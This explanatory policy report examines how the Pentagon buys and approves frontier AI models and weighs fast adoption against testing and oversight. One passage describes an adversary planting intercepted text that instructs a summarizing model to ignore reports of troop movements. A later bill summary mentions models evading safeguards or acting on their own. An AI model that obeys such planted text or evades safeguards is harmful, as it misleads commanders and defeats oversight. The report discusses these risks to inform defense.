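# Whether Defense Procurement Can Adopt Frontier AI Safely and Quickly

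## How the US military buys software, and what a frontier model changes

Defense procurement is the process by which a military decides what it needs, pays for it and gets it to the troops. The US buyer is the Department of Defense. The Trump administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025, and recent official documents use that name, but the legal name is unchanged. The department now wants to buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and to field them within weeks of their release. Private companies build nearly all of these models. The Pentagon's buying rules were developed for ships, aircraft and custom software that contractors write, and a commercial AI model is not much like any of these.

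Much of the public evidence on how well those rules work comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Following one purchase through the system makes the other bodies' roles easier to understand. Suppose the intelligence staff of an Army division wants a model that reads several hundred incoming reports overnight, some of them classified Secret, and drafts a morning summary for the commander.

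### Stating the need, finding the money, signing

The military must first write down what it needs. Until recently the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers from across the services, checked the services' requirements under a process called JCIDS. Pentagon leaders began shutting JCIDS down in August 2025. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) left each service to settle its own requirements. Slides in MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process* describe the replacement, in force since January 15, 2026, which keeps a separate process for urgent needs. In an ongoing conflict, the Joint Staff has 15 days to confirm a need, and the first equipment should reach troops within a year. For an anticipated conflict, the limits are 45 days and two years. Even one year is a long time in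 the life of a frontier model.

The division's summarizer would probably avoid most of this. Programs on the Pentagon's software pathway were already exempt from JCIDS, and the Army can put a capability needs statement through its own process.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that vendors sometimes offered AI features no agency had asked for. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, acquired a chatbot this way, as an extra in software for tracking building maintenance. Such purchases are fast, but the contract may contain no terms about AI, which leaves the agency exposed to unexpected costs and to models that become less reliable over time.

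Funding tends to take longer than paperwork. The services draft budgets, the Pentagon's comptroller and cost-analysis office review them, and Congress appropriates the funds. Planning for a given year starts roughly two years ahead, so a unit that discovers a useful model will rarely have a budget line for it. The reform that ended JCIDS also created a Joint Acceleration Reserve. For the reserve, the Pentagon sets aside money in each budget cycle, starting with fiscal year 2027, to support promising projects until regular funding arrives. The reserve is for problems that the services share, so a summarizer for one division is unlikely to qualify.

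The staff might instead take the idea to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military quickly. DIU would help find a company but would not usually pay. According to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), the military organizations that partnered with DIU put up more than 90 percent of the money for its prototypes between fiscal years 2016 and 2023. The other obvious choice is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, which made the July 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

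A contracting officer, or an agreements officer for the more flexible kind of deal, then signs for the government. These officers work under a portfolio acquisition executive, a post that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created as part of an overhaul in November 2025. According to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), a summary of the overhaul by the law firm Covington, these executives supervise the contracting officers and decide on cost, schedule and performance for a whole group of programs, with speed as the priority. The U.S. Air Force (2026) gave its acquisition executives the new title in July. Hegseth made these changes by memo, which left the procurement statutes unchanged.

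### Contract types and management pathways

People in this field use "route" for three different choices an officer has to make: the legal terms of the deal, how to pick a company, and how the program will run afterwards.

| Route | What it settles | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contract | Legal terms | Follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's standard rulebook. Includes orders from price lists that the government has already negotiated. |
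| Other transaction agreement (OTA) | Legal terms | Sits outside the FAR. The two sides negotiate their own terms, mostly for prototypes and sometimes for production. |
| Commercial solutions opening (CSO) | Choice of company | A short competition built around pitches. DIU uses it to award prototype OTAs. |
| Software acquisition pathway | Running the program | The program must show software fit for operational use within a year of first committing money, then deliver new capabilities at least yearly. |
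| Middle tier of acquisition | Running the program | Either a working prototype within five years, or production that starts within six months and reaches the troops in full within five years. |

The OTA is the least familiar of these outside Washington. Congress first allowed it in 1989, for the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and later extended it to the whole department and to production. Companies that seldom sell to the government like it because they can avoid special accounting systems and bargain over intellectual property. But oversight is weaker, especially of costs. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) puts the Pentagon's spending commitments through OTAs at $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024.

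By law, a prototype OTA must meet at least one of four conditions:

1. A "nontraditional" defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part.
2. Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
3. Government and industry share the cost in a set way.
4. A senior procurement official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

A frontier AI company would have little trouble meeting the first condition. GAO lists even Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor, in a table that shows it among the ten largest recipients of OTA money. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can move to production with the same company without a new competition.

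A commercial solutions opening (CSO) often comes just before an other transaction agreement (OTA). The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) publishes a problem rather than a specification, and companies answer in no more than about five pages or 15 slides. DIU invites some of them to pitch, asks the best for full proposals, and negotiates. It aims to make an award 60 to 90 days after a company's proposal, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that awards took about 172 days on average.

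Officers can combine these routes because the routes settle different things. A software-pathway or middle-tier program can use either a standard contract or an OTA. A program can also change its contract type partway. GAO examined 18 weapon programs that had used OTAs for prototypes, and ten of them planned to move to standard contracts for production, partly because officials wanted a better view of the contractor's costs.

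In March 2025, Hegseth's memo *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (Department of Defense, 2025) made the software pathway the preferred one for software development. It also made CSOs and OTAs the default way of choosing and signing companies within that pathway, wherever the legal conditions allow. *US Army to Prioritize CSOs, OTAs In Software Acquisition* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the Army followed in August 2026 with its own memo putting CSOs and OTAs first. The division's summarizer would now most likely start on the software pathway, with a CSO and then an OTA. The agreement sets what the company owes the Army, while the pathway sets how often the Army must deliver something and who checks that it is useful.

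The pathway's governing policy, which Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* reproduces, describes the pathway as a way to acquire custom software developed for the department. A rented frontier model is not custom software. The Army would develop only the layer around it: the connection to the report feeds, the standing instructions to the model, the screen the staff officer sees, and the access controls. The pathway suits that layer well, but it has less to offer for the model itself, beyond a stated preference for using existing services, including commercial ones, over building new ones.

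### Approval, testing, fielding, upkeep

After signing an agreement, the division still needs accreditation for the system before using it. This is formally an authorization to operate (ATO), in which a senior official accepts the security risk of running the system on a military network. The Pentagon's chief information officer sets the security standards. Because the model would run in a cloud, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's shared computing, also has to clear the cloud service. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to how sensitive their data may be. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data and Level 6 covers data up to Secret, so the division needs Level 6.

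Separate people handle testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the product works as designed. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's operational test office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets policy for operational testing, oversees designated programs and reports on them independently. It would probably not oversee a small tool for one division, and the Army would do the testing. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War's chief information officer in force across the department since September 8, directs the office to have testers plan early and accept validated results from automated tests as evidence. The instruction does not cover software funded from research and prototyping budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use, so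 it might not cover a trial version of the summarizer.

The program office under the portfolio executive then handles fielding, which means setting up accounts, connecting the data and training people. Pentagon buyers call the move from a finished prototype to a production contract or lasting use "transition", and many projects never reach it. Upkeep lasts as long as the division uses the tool and requires renewing licenses, fixing faults and, on the software pathway, asking users at least once a year whether the software is worth its cost.

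License fees alone can stop an AI program. Army officials told GAO about proposals to supply targeting software for a new infantry combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The fees would have exceeded $500 million a year across the fleet, and the Army turned the proposals down.

### What is different about a frontier model

The Army would usually rent access to the model behind its summarizer, which would run on servers belonging to the supplier or a cloud company, rather than receive a copy. The supplier would maintain the model but could also change, restrict or withdraw it, whereas a unit can often keep running its version of older software even if the contractor goes out of business.

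Renting AI is already normal. GAO analyzed 44 contracts and agreements behind its 13 cases and found that most of those it assessed were for services. Some officials said the quality of the vendor's service mattered more to results than the quality of the algorithm. This may not carry over to frontier models, because the contracts date from 2018 to early 2025 and many cover narrower systems, such as software that picks out objects in images.

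The supplier also replaces the model every few months and eventually retires the old one, which is faster than procurement usually moves. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, by which time an agency is no longer buying innovation. Staff on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, made a related complaint about the usual pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance. The software pathway is much quicker, but its requirement to release at least once a year is designed for programs that control their own releases. With a frontier model, the supplier decides when the important release happens.

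GAO gives a slightly different reason for constant checking, pointing to the legal definition of AI, under which systems keep learning from new data. That description fits a hosted frontier model only loosely, because such a model generally does not learn from each night's reports. It changes when the supplier ships a new version or adjusts the settings and filters around it, possibly without the user noticing.

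Under the Department of War instruction, software teams should work from measurable, testable requirements that they can trace to mission-critical functions. That is hard but possible for a payroll system. But nobody wrote a rule for how a frontier model should weigh contradictory reports. Its behavior comes from training on enormous amounts of text, and it may summarize the same reports differently from one run to the next. Testers can sample that behavior but cannot check it line by line against a specification. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

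Finally, one model serves thousands of uses. Operational testers traditionally test whether a single system does its mission. The model that summarizes the division's reports can also write code, draft orders or suggest targets, and its users will find jobs for it that no requirements document listed. The Pentagon already offers its staff commercial models for general use on unclassified work through its GenAI.mil portal. Testing the model in general therefore reveals only a little about any one use, and testing each use separately would take thousands of tests.

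The Pentagon already rents office software that its supplier updates remotely. But a new version of a frontier model might change the substance of what a commander reads, which an update to an email program rarely does.

### What "safe" and "quick" mean

Arguments about military AI often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by "safe".

When a security officer calls a system safe, they mean it is secure against intrusion. Accreditation is meant to check whether an adversary could read the summarizer's Secret reports or tamper with the system. A tester means that the system is reliable at its task, so its summaries are accurate and don't leave out the one report that mattered. A military lawyer means that it is used within law and policy. The staff might feed the tool private data about Americans that they have no authority to collect, or treat its summaries as target lists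 without the review that policy requires. Commanders and their lawyers are accountable for such misuse, and the supplier may try to set its own limits in the contract.

A system can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. A fully accredited summarizer may still get the facts wrong, and an accurate one may serve an unlawful purpose, with its accuracy making the misuse more tempting. Some failures fall under more than one check. For example, an enemy could plant a message for the division to intercept, containing text that instructs the model to ignore reports of troop movements. That would be both an intrusion and a failure of reliability, even without a break-in of the usual kind.

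"Quick" has the same problem. It can mean fast to sign, which is the time between a request and an agreement. DIU's target covers this period, and it is the one that CSOs and OTAs mainly shorten. It can mean fast to approve, which is the wait for accreditation and any required testing. It can also mean fast into real use, when troops rely on the tool in their daily work. Real use is the hardest to measure, because an account that nobody opens still counts as a delivered license. The division could have its agreement in three months and still wait another year for a summary.

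For ordinary software, a program signs an agreement once and approves later updates as it makes them. With a frontier model, the program has to repeat some of the approval, the testing and the work of getting users to trust the model whenever the supplier releases a new version. It does not have to sign again if the agreement already covers the supplier's later models. Signing quickly therefore saves time only once, while any delay in approval recurs with every release.

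## The case for adopting first and removing barriers

The Pentagon's leaders and the White House see the delay in fielding each new AI model as itself a danger to troops. They want to field models first and fix faults as users find them, and to waive approval steps that no law requires. Hegseth set out this view in a January 9 AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). President Trump followed on June 5 with orders to the military and the intelligence agencies in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

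### What delay costs

The argument begins with the gap between the AI that soldiers can use and the AI that everyone else can use. Anyone can pay for a frontier model on the day a company releases it. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, and the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil three years later. Trump told agencies to close the "capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff can use.

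Slow approval can make that gap permanent. Suppose a supplier releases a model every four months and the military takes six months to approve each one. The division's intelligence staff would then always be one or two models behind the public. If approval took one month, they would have the current model for three months out of every four.

Advocates of adopting first argue that rivals will not wait while the Pentagon completes its paperwork. Trump wrote that "undue bureaucracy" slowed American adoption while competitors kept deploying AI and autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Neither the presidential memorandum nor the Pentagon strategy includes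 a measure of how fast rivals are fielding these tools.

Supporters also argue that most approval steps guard against lesser harms than falling behind. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate on the administration's approach. The team defending it argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. Both teams agreed that speed was crucial, but they disagreed about whether rapid acceleration works as a security strategy or leads to escalation.

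Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon now treats barriers in accreditation, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Commanders weigh operational risks against one another, so they would weigh a six-month wait for accreditation against the security breach that accreditation is meant to prevent.

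The best part of the case is probably its safety argument for speed. Hegseth wrote that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If a new model misses fewer important reports than the old one, every month of waiting means more missed reports. Trump likewise expects AI to make operations more precise and spare civilians, so delay could mean more deaths as well as lost advantage. But a model can be better in general and worse at the one task a unit relies on. The case also makes a very broad comparison between keeping all approvals and falling behind China, while an official usually has to decide whether one check on one system is worth two more weeks.

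### The January strategy memorandum

Hegseth's stated aim is an "AI-first" force. He named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. Their risks differ greatly. One project, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all classification levels. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.

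The provision that most directly affects buyers requires the CDAO to arrange a schedule with suppliers that lets the Pentagon deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Those 30 days have to cover accreditation, any testing and installation. A company that takes four months to get its newest model onto a Secret network could lose the division's business to one that takes three weeks, even if the slower company's model writes better summaries.

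Hegseth set one other "primary" criterion, model objectivity, by which he means freedom from ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers. Neither criterion measures how well a model does a particular military job. That is assessed afterwards, when the CDAO is to track how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. Leaders are to rely mainly on those figures when deciding what to keep funding.

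Hegseth ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly under Michael's office. It can waive requirements that are not in statute and pass other obstacles up for quick decisions. Read literally, the waiver power covers many of the Pentagon's own security and testing policies, but not laws on spending or competition. The memorandum also requires any office that refuses the CDAO's request for data to justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

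Security approvals are meant to move faster through reciprocity, in which one official accepts an accreditation that another part of the department has already granted. If the Air Force had cleared a model and its cloud service for Secret data, the Army could concentrate on its own parts of the summarizer, such as the report feeds and access controls.

The CDAO must also report every month on how quickly the seven projects deploy and how long each operational cycle takes. It ranks a wider set of AI efforts by speed and impact. Program managers must insist on modular design, with published interfaces that let a third party connect new components without the original contractor's help. Modularity would let the division replace one company's model with another's and keep the rest of the tool.

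Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that the department has to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and in that sense he was telling the department to tolerate some misbehavior by models. But officials also use it for agreement among offices and policies, as Hegseth did elsewhere in the memorandum with "aligned" and "aligns", so he may have meant that the department should not wait for everyone to agree. In either case, he ranked the two risks without estimating them and made no exception for systems close to weapons.

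He wanted "rapid and secure" development of AI agents, and data releases that follow security guidelines. He gave testing much less attention than security, and the phrase "test and evaluation" appears once, in the list of blockers to eliminate.

### What Trump ordered in June

Trump's memorandum, usually called NSPM-11, calls for much more assurance. It replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. That description fits the first two of NSPM-11's four pillars better than the other two.

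Under the adoption pillar, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay". Under the adaptation pillar, they should start with commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and build or customize their own where security or the mission rules those products out.

The assurance pillar requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, as the memorandum defines those terms. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance outside the conditions its designers intended. People can shape a steerable system's internal behavior toward chosen objectives, and they can monitor a controllable system and take corrective action. Agencies must test, evaluate, validate and verify what they adopt, and ensure that no company can, without government approval,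 disable or materially change a model that troops depend on. The last requirement adds an approval step for some updates, which will not be easy to fit inside 30 days.

Under accountability, commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use. The pillar rules out using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the Biden administration routed voluntary tests of frontier models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Trump brought testing inside the national security agencies and made assurance a condition of the contract. On paper that is a stronger duty, since a supplier has to meet the terms of its contract.

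Trump also ordered agencies to use models from several suppliers, and blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The Pentagon had already begun to do this. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum cites May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on classified networks.

The memorandum set eleven dated tasks, four due after 90 days and seven after 120.

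| Due in 2026 | Task | Lead officials |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | Defense Secretary |
| September 3 | Issue a policy governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget office |
| September 3 | Issue a classified annex | Not specified |
| September 3 | Draw up a roadmap for computing power, including an AI test range | President's science adviser, White House budget office |
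| October 3 | Revise procurement to take on the most advanced models quickly from several suppliers | Defense Secretary, intelligence chiefs |
| October 3 | Form partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI from threats such as copying by adversaries | Defense and Energy Secretaries, intelligence chiefs |
| October 3 | Start joint exchanges of data and models | Defense and Energy Secretaries, intelligence chiefs |
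| October 3 | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| October 3 | Create an AI curriculum for national security staff | Defense Secretary, Director of National Intelligence |
| October 3 | Write a joint strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | Defense Secretary, intelligence chiefs |
| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Defense Secretary, intelligence chiefs |

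No agency appears to have announced by early December 2026 that it had met any of these deadlines. Agencies may have met some without announcing it, since the annex is classified and officials review the risk strategy and test methods before publishing anything. The Pentagon's chief information officer did sign the Accelerated Mission Software instruction on August 31 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), but that instruction is not one of the eleven tasks.

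Directive 3000.09 is easier to follow because the Pentagon published the version now in force. *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023) requires that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and undergo rigorous verification and realistic testing. The update was still pending on July 24, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for revising the directive's definitions and keeping its basic structure. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. The directive applies only to weapons, so it would not cover the division's summarizer. It would matter if the Army connected the same model to a weapon that selects targets.

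Five of the eleven tasks concern governance, security or testing, so the White House wants more than speed. The order of events is more worrying, because Hegseth set the 30-day goal in January, while the shared testing methods were not due even for internal review until October.

### What has to be true for the case to work

The case for removing barriers depends on approvals being the main cause of delay. The three years between ChatGPT's release and the opening of GenAI.mil are consistent with that, but they do not show how much of the wait came from accreditation and how much from money, contracts or lack of interest. Money is the hardest of these to speed up, because it depends on Congress. Hegseth addressed this by pointing to the Joint Acceleration Reserve and to funds from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 budget law. Still, if the division has no budget for a summarizer, cutting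 the tool's accreditation from six months to one week would not help.

The case also depends on users noticing faults and someone repairing them in time. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to put tools in operators' hands, collect feedback "within days not years" and send out updates quickly. For much office work this is a sensible way to learn. If the summarizer gets a unit's name wrong, a staff officer will probably spot it, and the Army can adjust its instructions to the model or ask the supplier for a fix. If the summarizer leaves out the one report that mattered, nobody will notice without reading all several hundred, which is the work the tool was supposed to remove. When a model helps choose a target, the feedback may arrive after the strike. The assumption that faults can be caught and repaired in time is much more plausible for GenAI.mil than for Agent Network, yet the memorandum sets the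 same expectations of speed for both.

Finally, the case assumes that more suppliers make the military more resilient. If one company withdraws its model, goes bankrupt or falls out with the government, the military can switch to another. That works only if the replacement is already accredited at the right Impact Level, someone has tested it on the task, and the tool is modular enough to accept it. Trump's memorandum could also reduce the number of suppliers. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

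Buying from more companies also means more approvals. If each company releases three models a year, the Pentagon has three new versions to check with one supplier and twelve with four. Unless each check takes much less work, adding suppliers will make the 30-day goal harder to meet.

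## The case for testing and oversight before wide use

In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one supplier of frontier models to eight on its most highly classified networks. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), it did not add testers, lawyers or computing power to match. Kane, Chaudhry and others on this side of the debate want the military to learn what a model gets wrong on a task before troops rely on it for that task, since nobody can undo a mistaken strike.

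### Kane and Chaudhry's argument

Jordan Kane spent nine years with the US government's watchdog for Afghanistan reconstruction. Hamza Chaudhry leads national security work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They agree with Hegseth that the barriers he removed should have gone sooner, but write that removing them was only half the job. To gain from AI, a military must use it widely, which requires trained people, computing power, usable data, a way to evaluate models and quick security approval. The Pentagon is short of all five, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot fix a shortage of engineers by waiving rules.

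As evidence, they point to Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects, which were due to give their first demonstrations in July. They report that the department missed that deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August. If approvals were the main obstacle, six months of removing them should have produced results. This is suggestive at best, since a classified demonstration would leave no public trace and six months is short for projects of this size.

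A program could test the military's older, single-task AI once and then field it for years, but it cannot do that with a frontier model. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often models make things up. Frontier models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and did so up to 94 percent of the time when asked about things that do not exist.

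Those figures probably overstate the risk for the Army division's summarizer. HalluLens was published in 2025, several generations of models ago, and its short questions require a model to recall facts from memory, whereas the summarizer would work from the reports it is given. The differences between models matter more than the rates themselves. Models that all counted as "frontier" differed threefold on the same kind of question, so a buyer can learn little from that label about how well a model will do a particular job.

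Kane and Chaudhry doubt that a human reviewer would catch these errors. People tend to defer to machine output that sounds confident, which researchers call automation bias, and a language model can present a wrong target in fluent prose with precise coordinates. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* examines how people hand over parts of their judgment to military AI, and rejects the common belief that the main risks lie in the technology itself.

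Two older cases show what this can lead to. In 2003, US Patriot air defense batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force found that crews had no way to question the system when its assumptions stopped holding. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. Officers put the error rate at about 10 percent, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

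Neither system was a frontier model, so the cases help show how people work under time pressure but are weak evidence of how often today's models fail. The Patriot was also a mature, narrow system that had undergone decades of testing. If a well-tested machine can still mislead its crew, an untested one is more worrying, but testing did not prevent the deaths.

The one measurement from US targeting software is also old. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has changed a great deal since then, and Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model inside it during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry object that nobody outside the program can find out whether the gap persists.

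They want three changes:

1. Hegseth should make workforce, computing, data and evaluation a pace-setting project of its own, with a budget and a single leader. He should judge it by engineers hired and computing power delivered, and ask Congress for dedicated money if it has not shifted funds within two years.
2. Fast-changing models should get provisional security accreditation by default, while a separate and independent check of whether the model does its job stays in place however fast accreditation becomes.
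3. Congress should pay for testing outside the Pentagon, at universities and federally funded research centers.

Testers would compare models with human analysts on classified data, try to trick the models with planted text, and repeat this for each new version. They would also measure how carefully operators check a model's output when working at wartime speed. The accreditation proposal is probably the most useful of the three, because it gives the advocates of speed much of what they want. The Army could approve a new model's security in weeks and still keep it out of a targeting cell until someone had compared its performance with an analyst's.

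### Offices and rules that are slow to replace

The Pentagon can cut testing staff faster than it can replace them. In May 2025 Hegseth gave its operational test office seven days to cut its staff roughly in half, while a new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. New institutions are also slow to build. Congress's defense act for fiscal year 2026 called for a protected environment for trying out AI, a team to assess models and a subcommittee to decide who is responsible for AI oversight. Kane and Chaudhry report that all three deadlines had passed by August and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

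The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, similarly complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum in June without replacing the framework that came with it. That framework prohibited some uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. Agencies must still act consistently with civil liberties, but they have little guidance on how. Small Wars Journal found the new memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance unusually clear, but noted that the memorandum sets up no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce it.

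EPIC published its objections four days after Trump signed. The governance policy he ordered for September could still restore some of what he removed.

EPIC also objects that Trump's memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", while the legal protections cover US persons, a category that includes some noncitizens, such as permanent residents. A presidential memorandum cannot take away those rights, as EPIC argues. But an intelligence analyst who follows the memorandum as a checklist may still conclude that a permanent resident's messages can be given to a model without those protections.

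### What a test would have to prove

Sean Courtney, a Navy lieutenant and engineer, makes a more technical argument for testing and oversight in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026). He regards the "assurance case" as the gold standard for approving AI. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that people can trust a system enough to field it in a stated range of situations.

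The Army might claim that the summarizer leaves out no more important reports than the officer who now does the job overnight. It would limit the claim to the kinds of reports this division handles and exclude target selection. Testers could check the claim by running the tool on past reports that experienced staff had already sorted, with some planted hostile messages mixed in. When the supplier replaced the model, the claim and its limits would stay the same, and testers would only have to repeat the test. Building the first case might take months, but repeating the test could take days.

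A 2024 Pentagon manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model cannot do well by having seen the answers. Buyers of frontier models often cannot check this because suppliers disclose little about their training data. The division is in an unusually good position to meet the requirement, because its Secret reports should never have been on the public internet.

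Courtney objects that each service decides for itself what counts as enough evidence, including sample sizes, statistical methods and which attacks to simulate. He gives the example of a tool that the Air Force has certified for predicting faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would start again, with no obligation to read the Air Force's results. Common standards would make testing more rigorous and reduce repeated work. He recommends tiered certification for AI and wants testers to attack systems during operational testing to find security flaws.

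### Grading the checks by what is at stake

Advocates of speed reply that waiting is also a risk, and that most people in the Pentagon would use these models for office work. Both points are fair. A month of testing would not be worthwhile for a tool that drafts travel memos.

Most holders of the opposing view accept this and propose to match the checks to the possible harm. The clearest text is a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced in June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It would have the Defense Secretary designate "high-consequence" uses, which must include:

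- selecting targets for nuclear weapons or launching them
- supporting decisions about lethal targeting, including by fusing intelligence or recommending targets
- cyber operations meant or likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems
- autonomous weapons
- analyzing individuals inside the United States
- anything else the secretary thinks could cause death, mission failure or serious violations of law if it went wrong

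Before troops could use AI operationally in one of these ways, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. That official would have to make sure the department had done realistic testing and legal review, documented the known ways the system fails, and prepared people to override it or work without it. The Pentagon would also have to keep logs and monitor the systems continuously. It would have to notify Congress 15 days before first fielding a category of such uses. In extraordinary circumstances it could give notice up to 48 hours afterwards, but it would still have to finish the tests beforehand.

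These requirements would not apply to uses outside the list or to trials in a controlled environment, so the Army could start experimenting with a new model on the day it came out. Gillibrand said her aim was "not to stifle technological progress", according to *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. The bill does go beyond grading in places. It would forbid AI to select nuclear targets and would ban most autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised defenses against incoming attacks.

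Grading is a better response to the point about office work than to the point about delay. Nobody knows whether a new model is better at a task until someone tests it on that task, so the commander also learns from the test whether the delay does any harm. This argument is convincing when a test takes days but much weaker when it takes six months.

The bill's approval rules do not specify whether a signed approval still applies after the supplier replaces the model. If it does not, an under secretary would have to sign again every few months for every high-consequence use.

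### The October bill on suppliers

In October, Gillibrand joined Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on a narrower bill that covers suppliers rather than uses. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the Defense Secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes what the companies would have to report.

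| When | What the supplier would report |
|---|---|
| Under the new rules | Its security practices, who has access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to its training, any break-ins or sabotage, and past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting on its own |
| At least every 90 days | Certification that this information is still accurate and complete |
| Within 72 hours of discovery | National security incidents, such as theft of weights |
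| Within seven days of finding the problem material | Serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior by the model |

The bill also provides for nonbinding guidance for companies. It would probably cover ways to reduce insider threats, espionage and other risks from a company's own staff, judging by a related House amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June.

The Army would learn within a week if a supplier caught its model dodging safeguards, which it might otherwise never hear about. But it would not learn whether the model misses important reports, because the supplier has no access to the division's work. A company might also fall below the rules' threshold if regulators counted only money spent, because agreements with the Pentagon often state a ceiling on spending, such as the $200 million in the July 2025 deals.

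The bill does not appear to have advanced since the senators proposed it. Its substance could still pass as part of the annual defense bill, where Banks has worked on similar language, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 also includes broader provisions that would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and AI into law, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central record of incidents.

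The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). By mid-October the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). As of November, Republicans had only weeks left before the arrival of a Democratic majority (Brest, 2026, *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

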